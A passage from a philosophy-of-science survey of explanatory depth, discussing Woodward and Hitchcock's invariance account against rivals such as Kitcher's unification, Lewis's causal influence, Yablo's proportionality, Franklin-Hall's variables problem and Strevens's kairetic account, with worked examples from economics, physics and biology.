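The words "at least as great" also allow a conflict with the containment test. A relation that holds in more structures than another may have the same degree of autonomy if the additional structures have no importance. But Woodward says that any properly behaved measure makes the containing range larger. Anyone who measures ranges by importance therefore has to give every possible change some weight, or accept that a range can grow without the explanation becoming deeper.

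In some cases, we can compare autonomy without choosing a measure. Woodward discussed one kind in 1997, in which two sets of equations fit the same data equally well. As an invented example, suppose that two friends encourage each other to exercise. F1 and F2 are the weekly hours each would exercise alone, and E1 and E2 are the hours they actually exercise:

> E1 = F1 + 0.5E2
>
> E2 = F2 + 0.5E1

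Solving these equations for E1 and E2 gives what econometricians call the reduced form:

> E1 = 1.33F1 + 0.67F2
>
> E2 = 0.67F1 + 1.33F2

If each friend would exercise for 3 hours alone, both sets of equations give 6 hours for each. Data about the friends as they are could not distinguish the two sets. But suppose the second friend stops caring what the first one does. She then exercises for 3 hours, and the first friend for 4.5. This changes only one coefficient in the original equations, and the equation for E1 still holds, but it changes all four coefficients in the reduced form. Anyone who kept using the old reduced form would still expect 6 hours from each friend.

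The two sets of equations also predict different results for interventions. If somebody made the first friend exercise for two more hours, the original equations predict that the second would exercise for one more hour. The reduced form predicts no change in her exercise, because E1 does not appear in the equation for E2. Both sets hold under changes in F1 and F2, but the original equations also hold under interventions like this one, so their range contains that of the reduced form.

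### Changes that matter to a science

When neither range contains the other, Woodward proposes that we consider which changes are important, which he thinks differs from one science to another. Physicists expect a fundamental law to still hold if they move a system to another place or time, rotate it, or set it moving at a constant velocity. A proposed law that failed these symmetry requirements would be unlikely to count as fundamental, whatever its other merits.

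Microeconomists often assume that people have consistent preferences and act to increase their own income or wealth. Drugs and brain surgery can make people behave differently, but most economists don't care about such exceptions, at least if these are rare in the population being studied. They care much more about whether a generalization would still hold after changes in people's information and beliefs, or in the incentives and relative prices people face. Many believe that only generalizations about individuals would hold after such changes, not relationships between economy-wide quantities such as inflation and unemployment.

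The Phillips curve shows why this matters. From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be lower when inflation was higher. According to some Keynesian models, this relationship would still hold if a government raised inflation to reduce unemployment. The economist Robert Lucas argued that it would not. As Woodward summarizes the argument, higher inflation reduces unemployment only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a favourable change in relative prices, and rational people will not make this mistake for long.

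A simplified model with invented numbers makes the failure easier to see. Let all quantities be percentages:

> unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as people expect 2 percent inflation, this reduces to a Phillips curve:

> unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

Now suppose that the government raises inflation from 2 to 6 percent.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Unemployment by the old curve |
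|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| While people still expect 2 percent | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Once people expect 6 percent | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The policy works at first. Once expectations catch up, unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the economy is on a new curve, with 8 in place of 6. Inflation is higher, and there are no additional jobs.

Whether this is a failure under an intervention depends on why expectations changed. If people learned from rising prices, expectations lie on the path from inflation to unemployment, and the old curve fails under a genuine intervention on inflation. If the government announced its plan, the announcement affected unemployment by a route that bypasses actual inflation, contrary to condition M3. The old curve then fails because a background condition changed. In both cases, a government that relied on the curve would not get the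 result it expected.

The equation with expected inflation ranks above the old curve by containment alone, since the curve is a special case of it. We need judgements of importance to say how bad the curve's failure is. The curve would also fail after a nuclear war or after radical brain surgery on the whole population, but economists don't count either as a defect. They object to its failure when expectations change because expectations would almost certainly change once a government tried to use the curve.

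### Whether importance depends on our interests

If importance contributes to depth, then the depth of an explanation may depend on who is asking. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* attributes to Woodward's 2003 book the view that the explanatory context determines which interventions are important. There is also psychological evidence that values affect which possibilities people consider. According to *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a contribution to a discussion on the Brains Blog, the probability that someone thinks of a possibility x is approximately proportional to:

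> F(x) × e^(V(x)/t)

F(x) is how frequent the person believes x is, V(x) is how valuable they think x would be, and t is a constant that controls how much V(x) matters. If t is 1 and two possibilities seem equally frequent, the one that seems better by one unit of value is about 2.7 times as likely to come to mind. A measure of importance based on what people naturally think of would therefore partly reflect what they would like to happen.

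Woodward answers that a science's expectations about invariance come from its past discoveries. Physicists expect symmetries because they have found laws that have them, and evidence can overturn such an expectation whatever physicists prefer. They expected every fundamental process to look the same in a mirror until experiments in 1957 showed that radioactive beta decay does not.

This answers part of the objection. Once we have specified which changes matter, it is a matter of fact whether a generalization holds under them, and whether anyone has found generalizations that do. But past discoveries can't explain why economists give so little weight to brain surgery, which is partly because surgery is rare among the people they study and partly because they have chosen to study markets. A neurologist could reasonably rank the same two generalizations about human choice in the opposite order.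 It seems best to accept that importance makes depth relative to a subject matter, which is much less worrying than making it relative to anyone's wishes.

Marcellesi has a different reason for rejecting importance as a measure. He also rejects the suggestion that a range is wider when it includes a greater *variety* of interventions. He bases both objections on an example about freezing water, in which the less detailed explanation seems better.

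### When accuracy and depth conflict

Hitchcock and Woodward write that "explanatory depth is not one-dimensional" and that the different ways of being deeper may conflict. Their main example is the conflict between accuracy and including more variables, as when the simple plant equation is compared with a physiological theory of growth. They think such conflicts are common in biology and the social sciences, where researchers fit low-level generalizations directly to observations.

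Cartwright gives specific reasons for the loss of accuracy in physics. To derive a *phenomenological law*, her term for a law based mainly on experiment, from a fundamental equation, physicists keep only a finite number of the factors that contribute to the system's energy. They also drop small terms from infinite series and replace equations nobody can solve with solvable ones.

Which explanation has the wider range in such a conflict depends on the tolerance for error. Suppose the physiological theory's predictions of the plant's height are off by 3 centimetres everywhere from 5 to 40 litres of water. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the theory's range contains that of the simple equation. If the tolerance is only 2 centimetres, the theory holds nowhere, not even for the plant's actual height.

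Marcellesi agrees with Weslake that each of these dimensions is a way of answering more what-if questions. If so, a conflict between dimensions is often like the case of equations A and B, where each generalization answers questions that the other doesn't. Hitchcock and Woodward give no rule for weighing these answers against each other, and a general rule seems unlikely. A supplier who wants to know what one firm will pay next month may do better with a detailed description in the style of institutional economics. A regulator who wants to know how prices would change if two firms merged needs the theory of industrial organization, even if it gets today's prices slightly wrong.

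## Range of invariance, scope and causal history

We could also measure how general an explanation is by the *scope* of its generalization, meaning the number of systems, or kinds of system, that meet the generalization's conditions and behave accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation, which Woodward co-wrote in 2023, uses this term and holds that greater scope does not by itself make an explanation deeper. Hitchcock and Woodward had argued the same in 2003.

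Scope corresponds to *other-object* counterfactuals, and range of invariance corresponds to *intervention* counterfactuals. For the plant that received 20 litres of water and grew to 70 centimetres, an other-object counterfactual is "If the plant next to it had received the same water and fertilizer, it would have reached 70 centimetres too." An intervention counterfactual is "If this plant had received 25 litres, it would have reached 80 centimetres." Only the intervention counterfactual gives any information about what this plant's height depends on.

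Woodward adds that scope concerns how many actual systems a generalization applies to, while range concerns what would happen under hypothetical changes. If a fire destroyed all but one of the springs of a certain type, the version of Hooke's law for that type would lose nearly all its scope, but its range would stay the same.

Hempel's theory gives his followers little reason to measure depth by scope, though they might want to. All universal laws are equally general in one sense, because each applies to every object. The law of free fall, for example, has the form "for any object, *if* it is a freely falling body, then it falls in such and such a time." We can still compare the scope of laws by counting only the objects that satisfy the if-clause. But for Hempel, the aim of an explanation is to show that the outcome was to be expected. If a stone took three seconds to fall, a true law about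 the stones in one village shows that this was to be expected just as well as a true law about all stones. A law with more instances may be better tested, and so more trustworthy, but here we assume that both laws are true.

### The conjunctive law

Hitchcock and Woodward's main argument against scope uses an artificial law. They join Galileo's law of falling bodies to the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and ask whether the result helps to explain why an object took three seconds to fall. The argument runs as follows:

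1. The conjunction has wider scope than Galileo's law, because it applies to gases as well as falling bodies.
2. If wider scope were enough for greater depth, the conjunction would explain the fall more deeply than Galileo's law alone.
3. It does not explain the fall more deeply.
4. Wider scope is therefore not enough for greater depth.

The third premise is an intuition, but Hitchcock and Woodward's account also supports it. We can work out from Galileo's law that the object fell 44.1 metres and that it would have taken two seconds to fall 19.6 metres. Adding the Boyle-Charles law lets us answer new questions about gases, but no new ones about the fall.

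However, the account must restrict which variables count. Suppose we write the fall time as t = √(h/4.9) + 0 × T, where T is the temperature of a gas in a laboratory. Changing both the height and the gas temperature is a testing intervention, because the fall time changes, and the formula still gives the right answer. The padded formula therefore seems to hold under more interventions than Galileo's law. The Stanford entry's remedy, which is suitable here, is to leave out any factor that makes no difference to the outcome. For example, the colour of a charged wire has no place in an explanation of its electric field.

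### Explaining one law by another

The same conjunction was also a problem for Hempel. In a footnote to a 1948 paper, he and Paul Oppenheim asked how to tell when deducing one law from another explains it. We can deduce Galileo's law, at least approximately, from Newton's laws, and this seems to explain it. We can also deduce it from the conjunction of Galileo's law and the Boyle-Charles law. That conjunction, like Newton's laws, has wider scope than Galileo's law, but this deduction explains nothing.

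Hitchcock and Woodward solve the problem by asking what the truth of Galileo's law depends on. Newton's laws imply that the law's constant would change with the Earth's mass or radius. If the Earth had twice its mass, the constant would be 9.8 instead of 4.9, and Galileo's law would be false. No intervention on a variable in the conjunctive law has this effect. Heating the gas may change its pressure, but the constant for falling bodies remains 4.9.

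This solution works well because Galileo's constant depends on two facts about the Earth that could have been different. A law that holds everywhere is harder to explain this way, because it is less clear what anyone could intervene on. Hitchcock and Woodward concede that not every explanation of a generalization fits their pattern.

### The microwave background

Hitchcock and Woodward also give an example of a generalization with very wide scope that is natural rather than a gerrymandered conjunction. Every region of the universe contains microwave radiation left over from the big bang, at a temperature of about 3 kelvin. They argue that this generalization, which they call K, is not explanatory despite its scope. K does not relate the temperature to anything that could take another value, so there seem to be no well-defined testing interventions for it. It would also have been false if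 conditions in the early universe had been slightly different.

If someone asks why the radiation near the Earth has a temperature of 3 kelvin, it seems unhelpful to answer that it has this temperature everywhere. Yet Hitchcock and Woodward allow that we could use K to derive many phenomena, and some of these derivations look like good explanations. For example, a small object far from any source of heat cools to about 3 kelvin *because* the radiation around it has that temperature.

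This is compatible with their account. The explanatory generalization here relates an object's temperature to the temperature of the radiation around it, and it would give a different temperature for the object if the radiation were warmer. K only provides the actual value of the explanans variable, so it belongs in the top line of the canonical form, not the middle line.

### Springs and neural circuits

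K fails to reach the threshold, so it cannot show whether scope adds depth to generalizations that do explain. Woodward's example of the spring is a better test. Suppose a certain type of spring pulls back with a force of 50 newtons per metre of stretch, up to 20 centimetres. One of these springs has been stretched by 10 centimetres and pulls back with 5 newtons. We can work out that it would have pulled back with 7.5 newtons at 15 centimetres, whether the universe contains one such spring or a billion. Woodward finds it counterintuitive that we should understand this spring any better because there are others like it.

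Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point about two neural circuits. N1 is highly conserved. It occurs in many kinds of animal, from snails to humans, and the same generalizations describe it in all of them. N2 occurs in only one species of snail. The generalizations about N1 have much greater scope, but both sets might be invariant under exactly the same interventions on neural structure. If so, Hitchcock and Woodward think neither set provides deeper explanations than the other.

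The Stanford entry improves on this example by using only one circuit, which removes any other differences between N1 and N2 that might affect our judgement. It asks whether our explanations of the circuit's behaviour would be any deeper if the circuit occurred in many kinds of animal rather than just one. It still answers no, but allows that the example is "perhaps more controversial" than the conjunctive law.

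I think it is controversial partly because scope can be *evidence* of range. In the drug trials Woodward discusses, researchers cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient, so they compare different patients to learn what would have happened to each. Similarly, if a circuit works the same way in snails and in humans, despite large differences in the surrounding body, this suggests that it would keep working in a snail if some of the snail's other features changed. The same reasoning could apply to a circuit that recurs in several AI models. But all we learn about the snail is that its circuit has a wider range than we knew. If experiments on snails had already established that range, finding the circuit in humans would add nothing to our explanation of the snail's behaviour.

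The entry takes the same view of systems that do not exist. Fodor and others have valued folk psychology, our everyday explanation of actions by beliefs and desires, partly because it would also apply to suitably similar Martians. According to the entry, this does not make it better at explaining what humans do. Weslake disagrees, because he thinks that applying to more possible systems adds to an explanation's depth.

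### Kitcher's threshold and continuum

Hitchcock and Woodward use the examples of K and the circuits against Philip Kitcher, who developed a theory of explanation as unification in the 1980s. Kitcher holds that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many phenomena, which reduces how many kinds of fact we have to accept as brute.

Kitcher's account of unification is more sophisticated than counting systems. The conjunctive law does not unify anything in his sense, because we would still derive facts about falling bodies and gases in two different ways. Kitcher could also deny that K unifies as much as it seems to, because a theory of the early universe from which we could derive K would leave us with fewer brute facts than K does.

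Hitchcock and Woodward's second objection is that Kitcher cannot have both a threshold for explanation and degrees of depth above it. The objection begins with how he handles two standard problem cases. In one, Mr Jones takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. In the other, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, although the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher argues that neither bad derivation belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies our beliefs. For example, our beliefs are more unified if we always explain men's failure to get pregnant by their sex than if we sometimes cite pills.

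For this to work, a derivation must explain *nothing* if there is a more unified alternative. But Newton's laws unify more than Galileo's law does, and relativity unifies more than Newton's laws, so neither Galileo's law nor Newton's laws would explain anything. The plant equation wouldn't either if there were a physiological theory of growth. Only the most unified theory would explain anything, which leaves no room for degrees of depth. If a less unified derivation can still explain, only less deeply, then Galileo's law is explanatory again, but there is no longer any reason to deny that the pills explain why Mr Jones is not pregnant.

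A unificationist might reply that Galileo's law survives within Newton's theory as an approximation, whereas better theories discard the derivation about pills. On this view, a derivation explains if we can recover it, at least approximately, from the best theory, and its depth depends on how much it unifies. But we can recover the bad derivations too. Our best biology implies that men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant, and optics and geometry let us calculate the flagpole's height from its shadow. The unificationist needs a reason to exclude these derivations, and it is hard to give one for the flagpole without mentioning that the pole causes the shadow.

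A more promising reply is to let interventions determine the threshold and use unification only to compare explanations above it. The pills and the shadow then explain nothing, because changing them would not change the outcome, and Galileo's law explains less deeply than Newton's. Hitchcock and Woodward's dilemma doesn't affect this combined view, because it has both a threshold and a continuum. They would need cases like the spring and the neural circuits to show that unification is the wrong measure of depth above the threshold. Those cases seem persuasive to me when the question is about one particular spring or snail. They seem less persuasive when the question is why so many different systems behave alike, but that is a different explanandum.

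### Lewis on causal history

David Lewis (1986) argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. This gives another way to measure explanations, since one can be better than another by providing more of that history.

Hitchcock and Woodward picture the event being explained as a point at the top of a page, with lines leading up to it that represent chains of causes. We can add information in the *vertical* dimension by going further back, for instance by explaining that the plant received 20 litres of water because the summer was wet, or by filling in the steps between the water and the plant's height. They agree with Lewis that such additions improve an explanation. But their seven ways of deepening an explanation mostly concern the *horizontal* dimension, which is how an effect depends on its causes at a single step.

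They argue that Lewis's theory leaves out this horizontal dimension. On his original account of causation, a basic causal claim amounts roughly to the counterfactual that if the cause had not occurred, the effect would not have occurred. This answers only one what-if question. Suppose the long charged wire carries a billionth of a coulomb per metre. At a distance of 10 centimetres, the field strength is about 180 volts per metre. If we learn only that this charge density caused this field strength, we can infer that the field would not have had this strength without that charge density. With the formula E = λ/(2πε₀r), we can also work out that doubling the charge would have given 360 volts per metre, and doubling the distance would have given 90. We could trace the wire's charge back through a hundred earlier causes without learning either of these facts.

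### Influence

Lewis later came much closer to Hitchcock and Woodward's view, though for a different reason. *Causation As Influence* (Lewis 2000) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The simple counterfactual test therefore wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

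Lewis points out that we usually think the same event could have happened a little later, and that there is no definite answer to how much later. This makes it hard to insist that a slightly later shattering would have been a different event. He therefore introduced *alterations* of an event, which are precise ways in which it, or something very like it, could have occurred. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations of the first would have led to corresponding alterations of the second. Causation is then influence, or a chain of influences.

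Hitchcock and Woodward match the parts of this definition with parts of their own account:

| Lewis's definition of influence | Hitchcock and Woodward's account |
|---|---|
| If the cause had been altered in various ways, the effect would have been altered in corresponding ways | The generalization is invariant under interventions |
| The alterations of the cause are "not-too-distant" | The generalization holds in a neighbourhood of the actual values |
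| At least some of the alterations of the effect differ from one another | Some of the interventions are testing interventions |

Jonathan Schaffer objected that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and Noordhof's *In defence of influence?* replies that Schaffer's discussion is defective in important places. Their dispute is about which events are causes, but for a theory of depth it matters more whether Lewis would count the pattern of influence as part of an explanation.

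Hitchcock and Woodward suspect that Lewis would not have counted the formula for the electric field as explanatory in itself. He denied that information about covering laws, the laws used in Hempel's kind of explanation, is itself explanatory. He might similarly have said that the formula helps to establish that the charge is a cause but explains nothing more. Hitchcock and Woodward think this would be a mistake, because someone who knows only that the charge is a cause knows that *some* change in the charge would change the field, but not how.

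Lewis's account also differs in what it measures by degree. Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, so his throw slightly affects how the bottle shatters. Lewis responds that Suzy's throw makes a much bigger difference. He is comparing the sizes of effects, which are independent of range of invariance. Suppose that one spring pulls back with an extra 5 newtons for each centimetre of stretch but breaks after 2 centimetres. Another pulls back with only an extra half newton per centimetre but can stretch by 20. Stretching the first spring by a centimetre makes ten times as much difference to the force, but the law for the second holds over ten times the range.

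### When is it the same system?

The distinction between range and scope assumes that we can distinguish a different state of the same system from a different system. Woodward's condition M1 requires an intervention to change a variable for the same individual. Yet one of Hitchcock and Woodward's examples of the greater range of Newton's laws is a fall on Mars, which is a different system from the Earth.

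Whether the fall on Mars belongs to range or to scope depends on what we take the system to be. If the system is the stone alone, the fall on Mars is another state of the same system, because somebody could carry the stone there and drop it. If the system is the stone together with the Earth, a fall on Mars involves a different system. The choice does not affect the comparison with Galileo's law, because Newton's formula has the wider range even if we consider only hypothetical changes to the Earth's mass and radius.

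In a footnote, Woodward discusses a harder case, in which the same version of Hooke's law, with the same constant, describes both plastic and copper springs. He says this increases the law's scope but not its range, because there may be no well-defined way to turn a plastic spring into a copper one, or at least none in which the law holds at every intermediate step.

This second possibility is doubtful. We could replace the plastic spring with copper one turn at a time, using turns from a copper spring with the same constant and the same number of turns. Each new turn is as stretchy as the one it replaces, so if the joints make no difference, the constant of the whole spring never changes and the law holds at every step. Woodward doesn't need to settle whether the result is still the same spring. Changing the material in this way would not change the force, so the replacement is not a testing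 intervention and, like a change in the price of tea, adds no depth.

Often, then, we can avoid the question of identity by asking whether the generalization has a variable for whatever differs between the two systems, and whether changing that variable would change the outcome. But this doesn't always work. Suppose a generalization gives the number of legs for each kind of animal: none for a trout, two for a raven and four for a kitten. It has a variable for the kind of animal, and the outcome differs from kind to kind. Without M1, it would seem to imply that a particular raven would have had four legs if it had been a kitten.

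Lewis avoided the corresponding problem about events by refusing to say whether an alteration is the same event or a different one. Woodward can't do this, because M1 applies only if we can say whether the individual is still the same.

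## Whether the account always favours more detail

For Hitchcock and Woodward, the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to turn a background condition into an explicit variable. If we kept doing this, we would end up with a variable for every particle involved, and an explanation of a rise in interest rates would have to describe every atom in the central bank. No economist wants such an explanation, and few would agree that their own explanations are shallow because they leave out the atoms.

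The objection runs as follows:

1. One explanation is deeper than another if it answers a greater range of what-if questions.
2. A description in fine variables settles the values of all coarser ones. If we know the exact shade of a target, we know whether it is red.
3. We can therefore rewrite any generalization about a coarse variable in terms of fine ones, and the new version answers every question that the old one did.
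4. The new version also answers questions that we cannot even state with the coarse variable, such as what would have happened with a slightly different shade.
5. The more detailed explanation is therefore always deeper.
6. But scientists often prefer the less detailed explanation, and not only because it is easier to use.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) concludes that by Hitchcock and Woodward's (2003) standard, high-level explanations such as those in biology and economics are "uniformly impoverished". She distinguishes two ways of adding detail. One is to open a black box. We can explain a car's acceleration by the pressure on the gas pedal alone, or add the parts of the engine that connect the pedal to the wheels. The longer explanation also covers what would have happened if one of those parts had failed, so the account clearly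 ranks it as deeper.

The other way is to describe the same feature more exactly. Suppose a car crashed on a bend that drivers can take safely at up to 30 miles an hour. We can say it crashed because it was going at 50 rather than 20, or because it was going at more than 30 rather than less. Franklin-Hall focuses on cases like this because Woodward had argued that the coarser description is sometimes better.

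### Proportionality

Woodward's argument relied on a requirement that the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. A cause is *proportional* to its effect if we describe it specifically enough to account for the effect, and no more specifically than that. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at no others, sees a scarlet target and pecks. The pigeon did peck because the target was scarlet, but "because the target was red" seems a better explanation, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

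In 2010, Woodward turned this idea into two conditions. A causal claim should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and only such information, so no two values of the cause variable should produce the same effect. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" violates the first condition, because it implies that the pigeon would have ignored crimson. A variable with a separate value for every shade violates the second, while one with the values "red" and "not red" satisfies both.

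Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, gives a similar reason why adding a truth can spoil an explanation. Suppose somebody says that Eve hallucinated because she took more than 1,000 milligrams of mescaline and is a lawyer. Both facts are true, but the speaker falsely suggests that her profession made a difference.

Proportionality can conflict with range of invariance. In the 2012 conference paper *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, Marcellesi considers two generalizations, G1 and G2, about why some water in a freezer is frozen rather than liquid. G1 cites a proportional cause. G2 holds under interventions at least as important as those for G1, and it answers a wider variety of what-if questions. Marcellesi still finds G1 intuitively deeper. He concludes that the theory of depth conflicts with proportionality, a requirement that Woodward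 himself accepts.

How convincing this is depends on what G2 adds. Suppose the freezer is at −18°C and, according to G1, the water is frozen below 0°C and liquid above. G2 might list the state of the water for every tenth of a degree. The list is clumsier than G1 but describes the same dependence. Or G2 might include the amount of salt in the water, and we could then work out that water with 23 percent salt would have stayed liquid in the same freezer. The freezing depended partly on the salt content, and it is hard to see why leaving it out would make G1 deeper. The example is a problem for the account only if G2 gets credit for answering questions such as "What if it had been −17.9°C?", where the answer is that nothing would have changed.

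### Why proportionality does not select the right level

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality cannot justify preferring high-level explanations, because the account allows anything with at least two possible values as a variable. Suppose the variable's values are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable satisfies both of Woodward's conditions, and proportionality gives us no reason to prefer "red". We can do the same for any event by describing its actual cause in as much detail as we like and choosing as the alternative some equally detailed state in which the event would not have happened.

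The variable "scarlet or cyan" leaves out every other colour, so we could add a requirement that Franklin-Hall calls *exhaustivity*. A variable's values should cover all the circumstances in which the effect would or would not occur. "Red or not red" then does better than "scarlet or cyan". But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if somebody had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers even more circumstances, so it should explain the pecking better than redness does.

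This seems absurd, and the same problem arises in real science. Ecologists might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. If we required exhaustivity, they would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or human hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, and so on.

Stability, by contrast, might seem to favour less detail. A red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. Food may make it peck only if moving air carries the smell. The claim about the long disjunction requires all these conditions, so it is less stable than the claim about red targets alone. Perhaps the best explanation balances exhaustivity and stability.

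Franklin-Hall replies that we can include the conditions in the variable: a red target in good light with intact nerves, or food in moving air, and so on. The variable then has one value in every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck, and the other value in all the rest. It satisfies proportionality, exhaustivity and stability perfectly, so we don't have to trade one off against another. Yet the resulting explanation amounts to little more than that the pigeon pecked because circumstances were such that it would peck.

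She concludes that the account needs a further restriction on variables, but is not satisfied with either of the two she considers. Interventionists could require variables to stand for what Lewis called natural properties, but Woodward wants to avoid such metaphysical commitments. Or they could follow John Campbell and prefer variables that we can already manipulate, but then the right level of explanation would depend on what technology we have. She adds that every causal theory of explanation faces some version of this problem.

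### Depth as abstraction

On some rival theories, abstraction is itself a source of depth. For Weslake, an explanation is deeper if it applies to more possible systems, including physically impossible ones. This resembles scope, except that the systems need not exist. The ideal gas law would also hold in a world where molecules obeyed Newtonian mechanics, whereas a quantum-mechanical explanation of a gas's pressure applies only to quantum-mechanical worlds like ours. Weslake therefore thinks the gas law would keep an advantage even if we could carry out every quantum-mechanical calculation.

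Michael Strevens developed another such theory, the *kairetic* account, in his book *Depth* (2008). He starts with a detailed causal model that entails the outcome, then removes details or makes them less specific for as long as the model still entails it. If a ball broke a window, he would remove the ball's colour and replace its exact mass with a range of masses. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference, so on this account unnecessary detail makes an explanation worse. To avoid a long disjunction, Strevens also requires the model to be *cohesive*, which means roughly that the causal processes it covers must be similar to one another. This is the sort of restriction Franklin-Hall asks for, though it requires some standard of similarity. Marcellesi argues that the kairetic account, with one minor change, also deals with irrelevant premises better than Woodward's account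 does.

### Woodward's revised requirement

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) concedes that the scarlet-cyan variable shows that his 2010 conditions are inadequate. He also accepts a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose that Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. The second condition counts against the generalization relating X to Y, because changing X from 3 to 22 does not change Y, but there is nothing wrong with the generalization.

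Woodward now requires that, other things being equal, we prefer causal claims that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes. The scarlet-cyan variable does badly because it leaves out all the other colours. But a complete list of shades, each marked "peck" or "no peck", now does just as well as "red or not red". He therefore no longer argues that the coarser explanation is better than the complete list, only that it is no worse.

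He rejects the long disjunction because it combines several variables into one. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon or not, whatever the colour of the target. A blindfold would stop the red target from having any effect, but tickling would still work. We can represent this with separate variables for colour and tickling, but not with one variable that records only whether at least one of the causes was present. So we can answer more what-if questions with the separate variables.

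Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, adds that an explanation of a single event should identify interventions that would have changed it. If we learn only that there was a red target or food or tickling, we do not know which to remove.

These replies deal with the disjunction by adding variables, but Franklin-Hall had already argued that once we allow networks of several variables as candidates, the account will favour the most detailed one. Woodward still needs to explain why we can stop adding detail.

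He replies in part that an explanation answers a question only if somebody can produce the answer. Nobody can derive the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics, even if it follows in principle. Richard Feynman said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later explained superconductivity by showing what it depends on.

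This rules out particle physics as a rival to economics for the foreseeable future. It helps less when we can also write out the detailed explanation, as with the list of shades or the complete description of a neural network. Woodward says that a derivation can count as an explanation even if no human could follow it.

### Temperature and the molecules of a gas

The other part of Woodward's answer is more important. It is a relation that he calls *conditional irrelevance*. Let E be the explanandum variable, X a set of coarse variables and Z a set of fine ones. Z is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

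- some interventions on X change E,
- some interventions on Z change E, and
- once an intervention has set X to certain values, no further intervention on Z that is consistent with those values changes E.

X then *screens off* Z from E. In the pigeon example, redness screens off the exact shade from pecking.

Woodward's main scientific example is a gas. A mole contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and giving the position and velocity of each takes six numbers, so the full description has about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. A mole of thin gas in 25 litres at 400 kelvin has a pressure of about 133 kilopascals. We could raise the pressure by speeding up the molecules, but that would also raise the temperature. If we sped up some molecules and slowed down others so that the temperature stayed the same, the pressure would almost certainly stay the same too. To explain the pressure, we can therefore replace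 all those numbers with the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas.

"Almost certainly" is necessary because there are exceptions. For N molecules of mass m in a thin gas, the pressure on a wall at right angles to the direction x is:

> P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V

Here ⟨vₓ²⟩ is the average squared speed in that direction. Normally the motion is shared equally among three directions. If all the molecules moved exactly left and right with the same total energy, the pressure on the left and right walls would triple to about 400 kilopascals, and the pressure on the other walls would be zero. Woodward says that the exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a random arrangement has zero probability of being one. This is slightly too strong for the pressure at a single instant, because *nearly* aligned motion would also give the wrong pressure and has a tiny but nonzero probability. But he allows conditional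 irrelevance to hold for most values of the fine variables rather than all of them.

However, temperature and volume do not screen off every fact about the molecules. According to the van der Waals equation, a mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 315 kelvin has a pressure of 104.4 kilopascals, and a mole of nitrogen has a pressure of 104.7, so the kind of molecule hardly matters when the gas is this thin. In 0.395 litres at the same temperature, nitrogen's pressure is about a third higher than carbon dioxide's, so temperature and volume no longer screen off molecular attraction and size. Adding variables for attraction and size deepens the explanation, while a list of molecular positions would add almost nothing.

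Conditional irrelevance also depends on what we want to explain. Woodward notes that thermodynamic variables are enough to explain much of a gas's behaviour, but that we need quantum mechanics to explain its specific heat, the energy it takes to warm the gas. Similarly, the total amount of water does not screen off the watering schedule from a plant's height, because water given on the last day of the season comes too late to help the plant grow.

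This shows what is wrong with the fourth step of the objection. We can set a gas to 400 kelvin in countless ways, each leaving the molecules in a different arrangement. If the ideal gas law is invariant under all these interventions, it already covers all these arrangements. Listing them separately divides the same range more finely without widening it. The same is true of the shades of red. The detailed explanation has a wider range only if some of the detail makes a difference, and in that case it seems right to call the explanation deeper.

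### How much of the 2003 account remains

Woodward's replies therefore keep the central idea of the 2003 account. The range of what-if questions an explanation answers is still the measure of depth, and the revised version of proportionality applies this measure to the choice of variables. Woodward has given up the second condition of 2010, which penalized unnecessary distinctions even if they left the range unchanged, and so would have added a separate virtue that could conflict with range, as in the freezer example. Stability is a clearer addition to the account, since, as Franklin-Hall points out, Hitchcock and Woodward did not count it as a virtue in itself.

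Work since 2021 has developed these ideas further. *Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's 2018 paper and argues that a higher-level explanation can be partly independent of the level below, because some of the finer details matter and others do not. In a more recent paper, Woodward discusses the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. These equations would have been false if the electromagnetic forces that hold molecules together had been different enough. The forces are therefore relevant to whether the equations hold, even if we can ignore molecular details when we use them.

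In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) measure proportionality using causal Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities attached. They still rely on Hitchcock and Woodward's approach to explanatory power.

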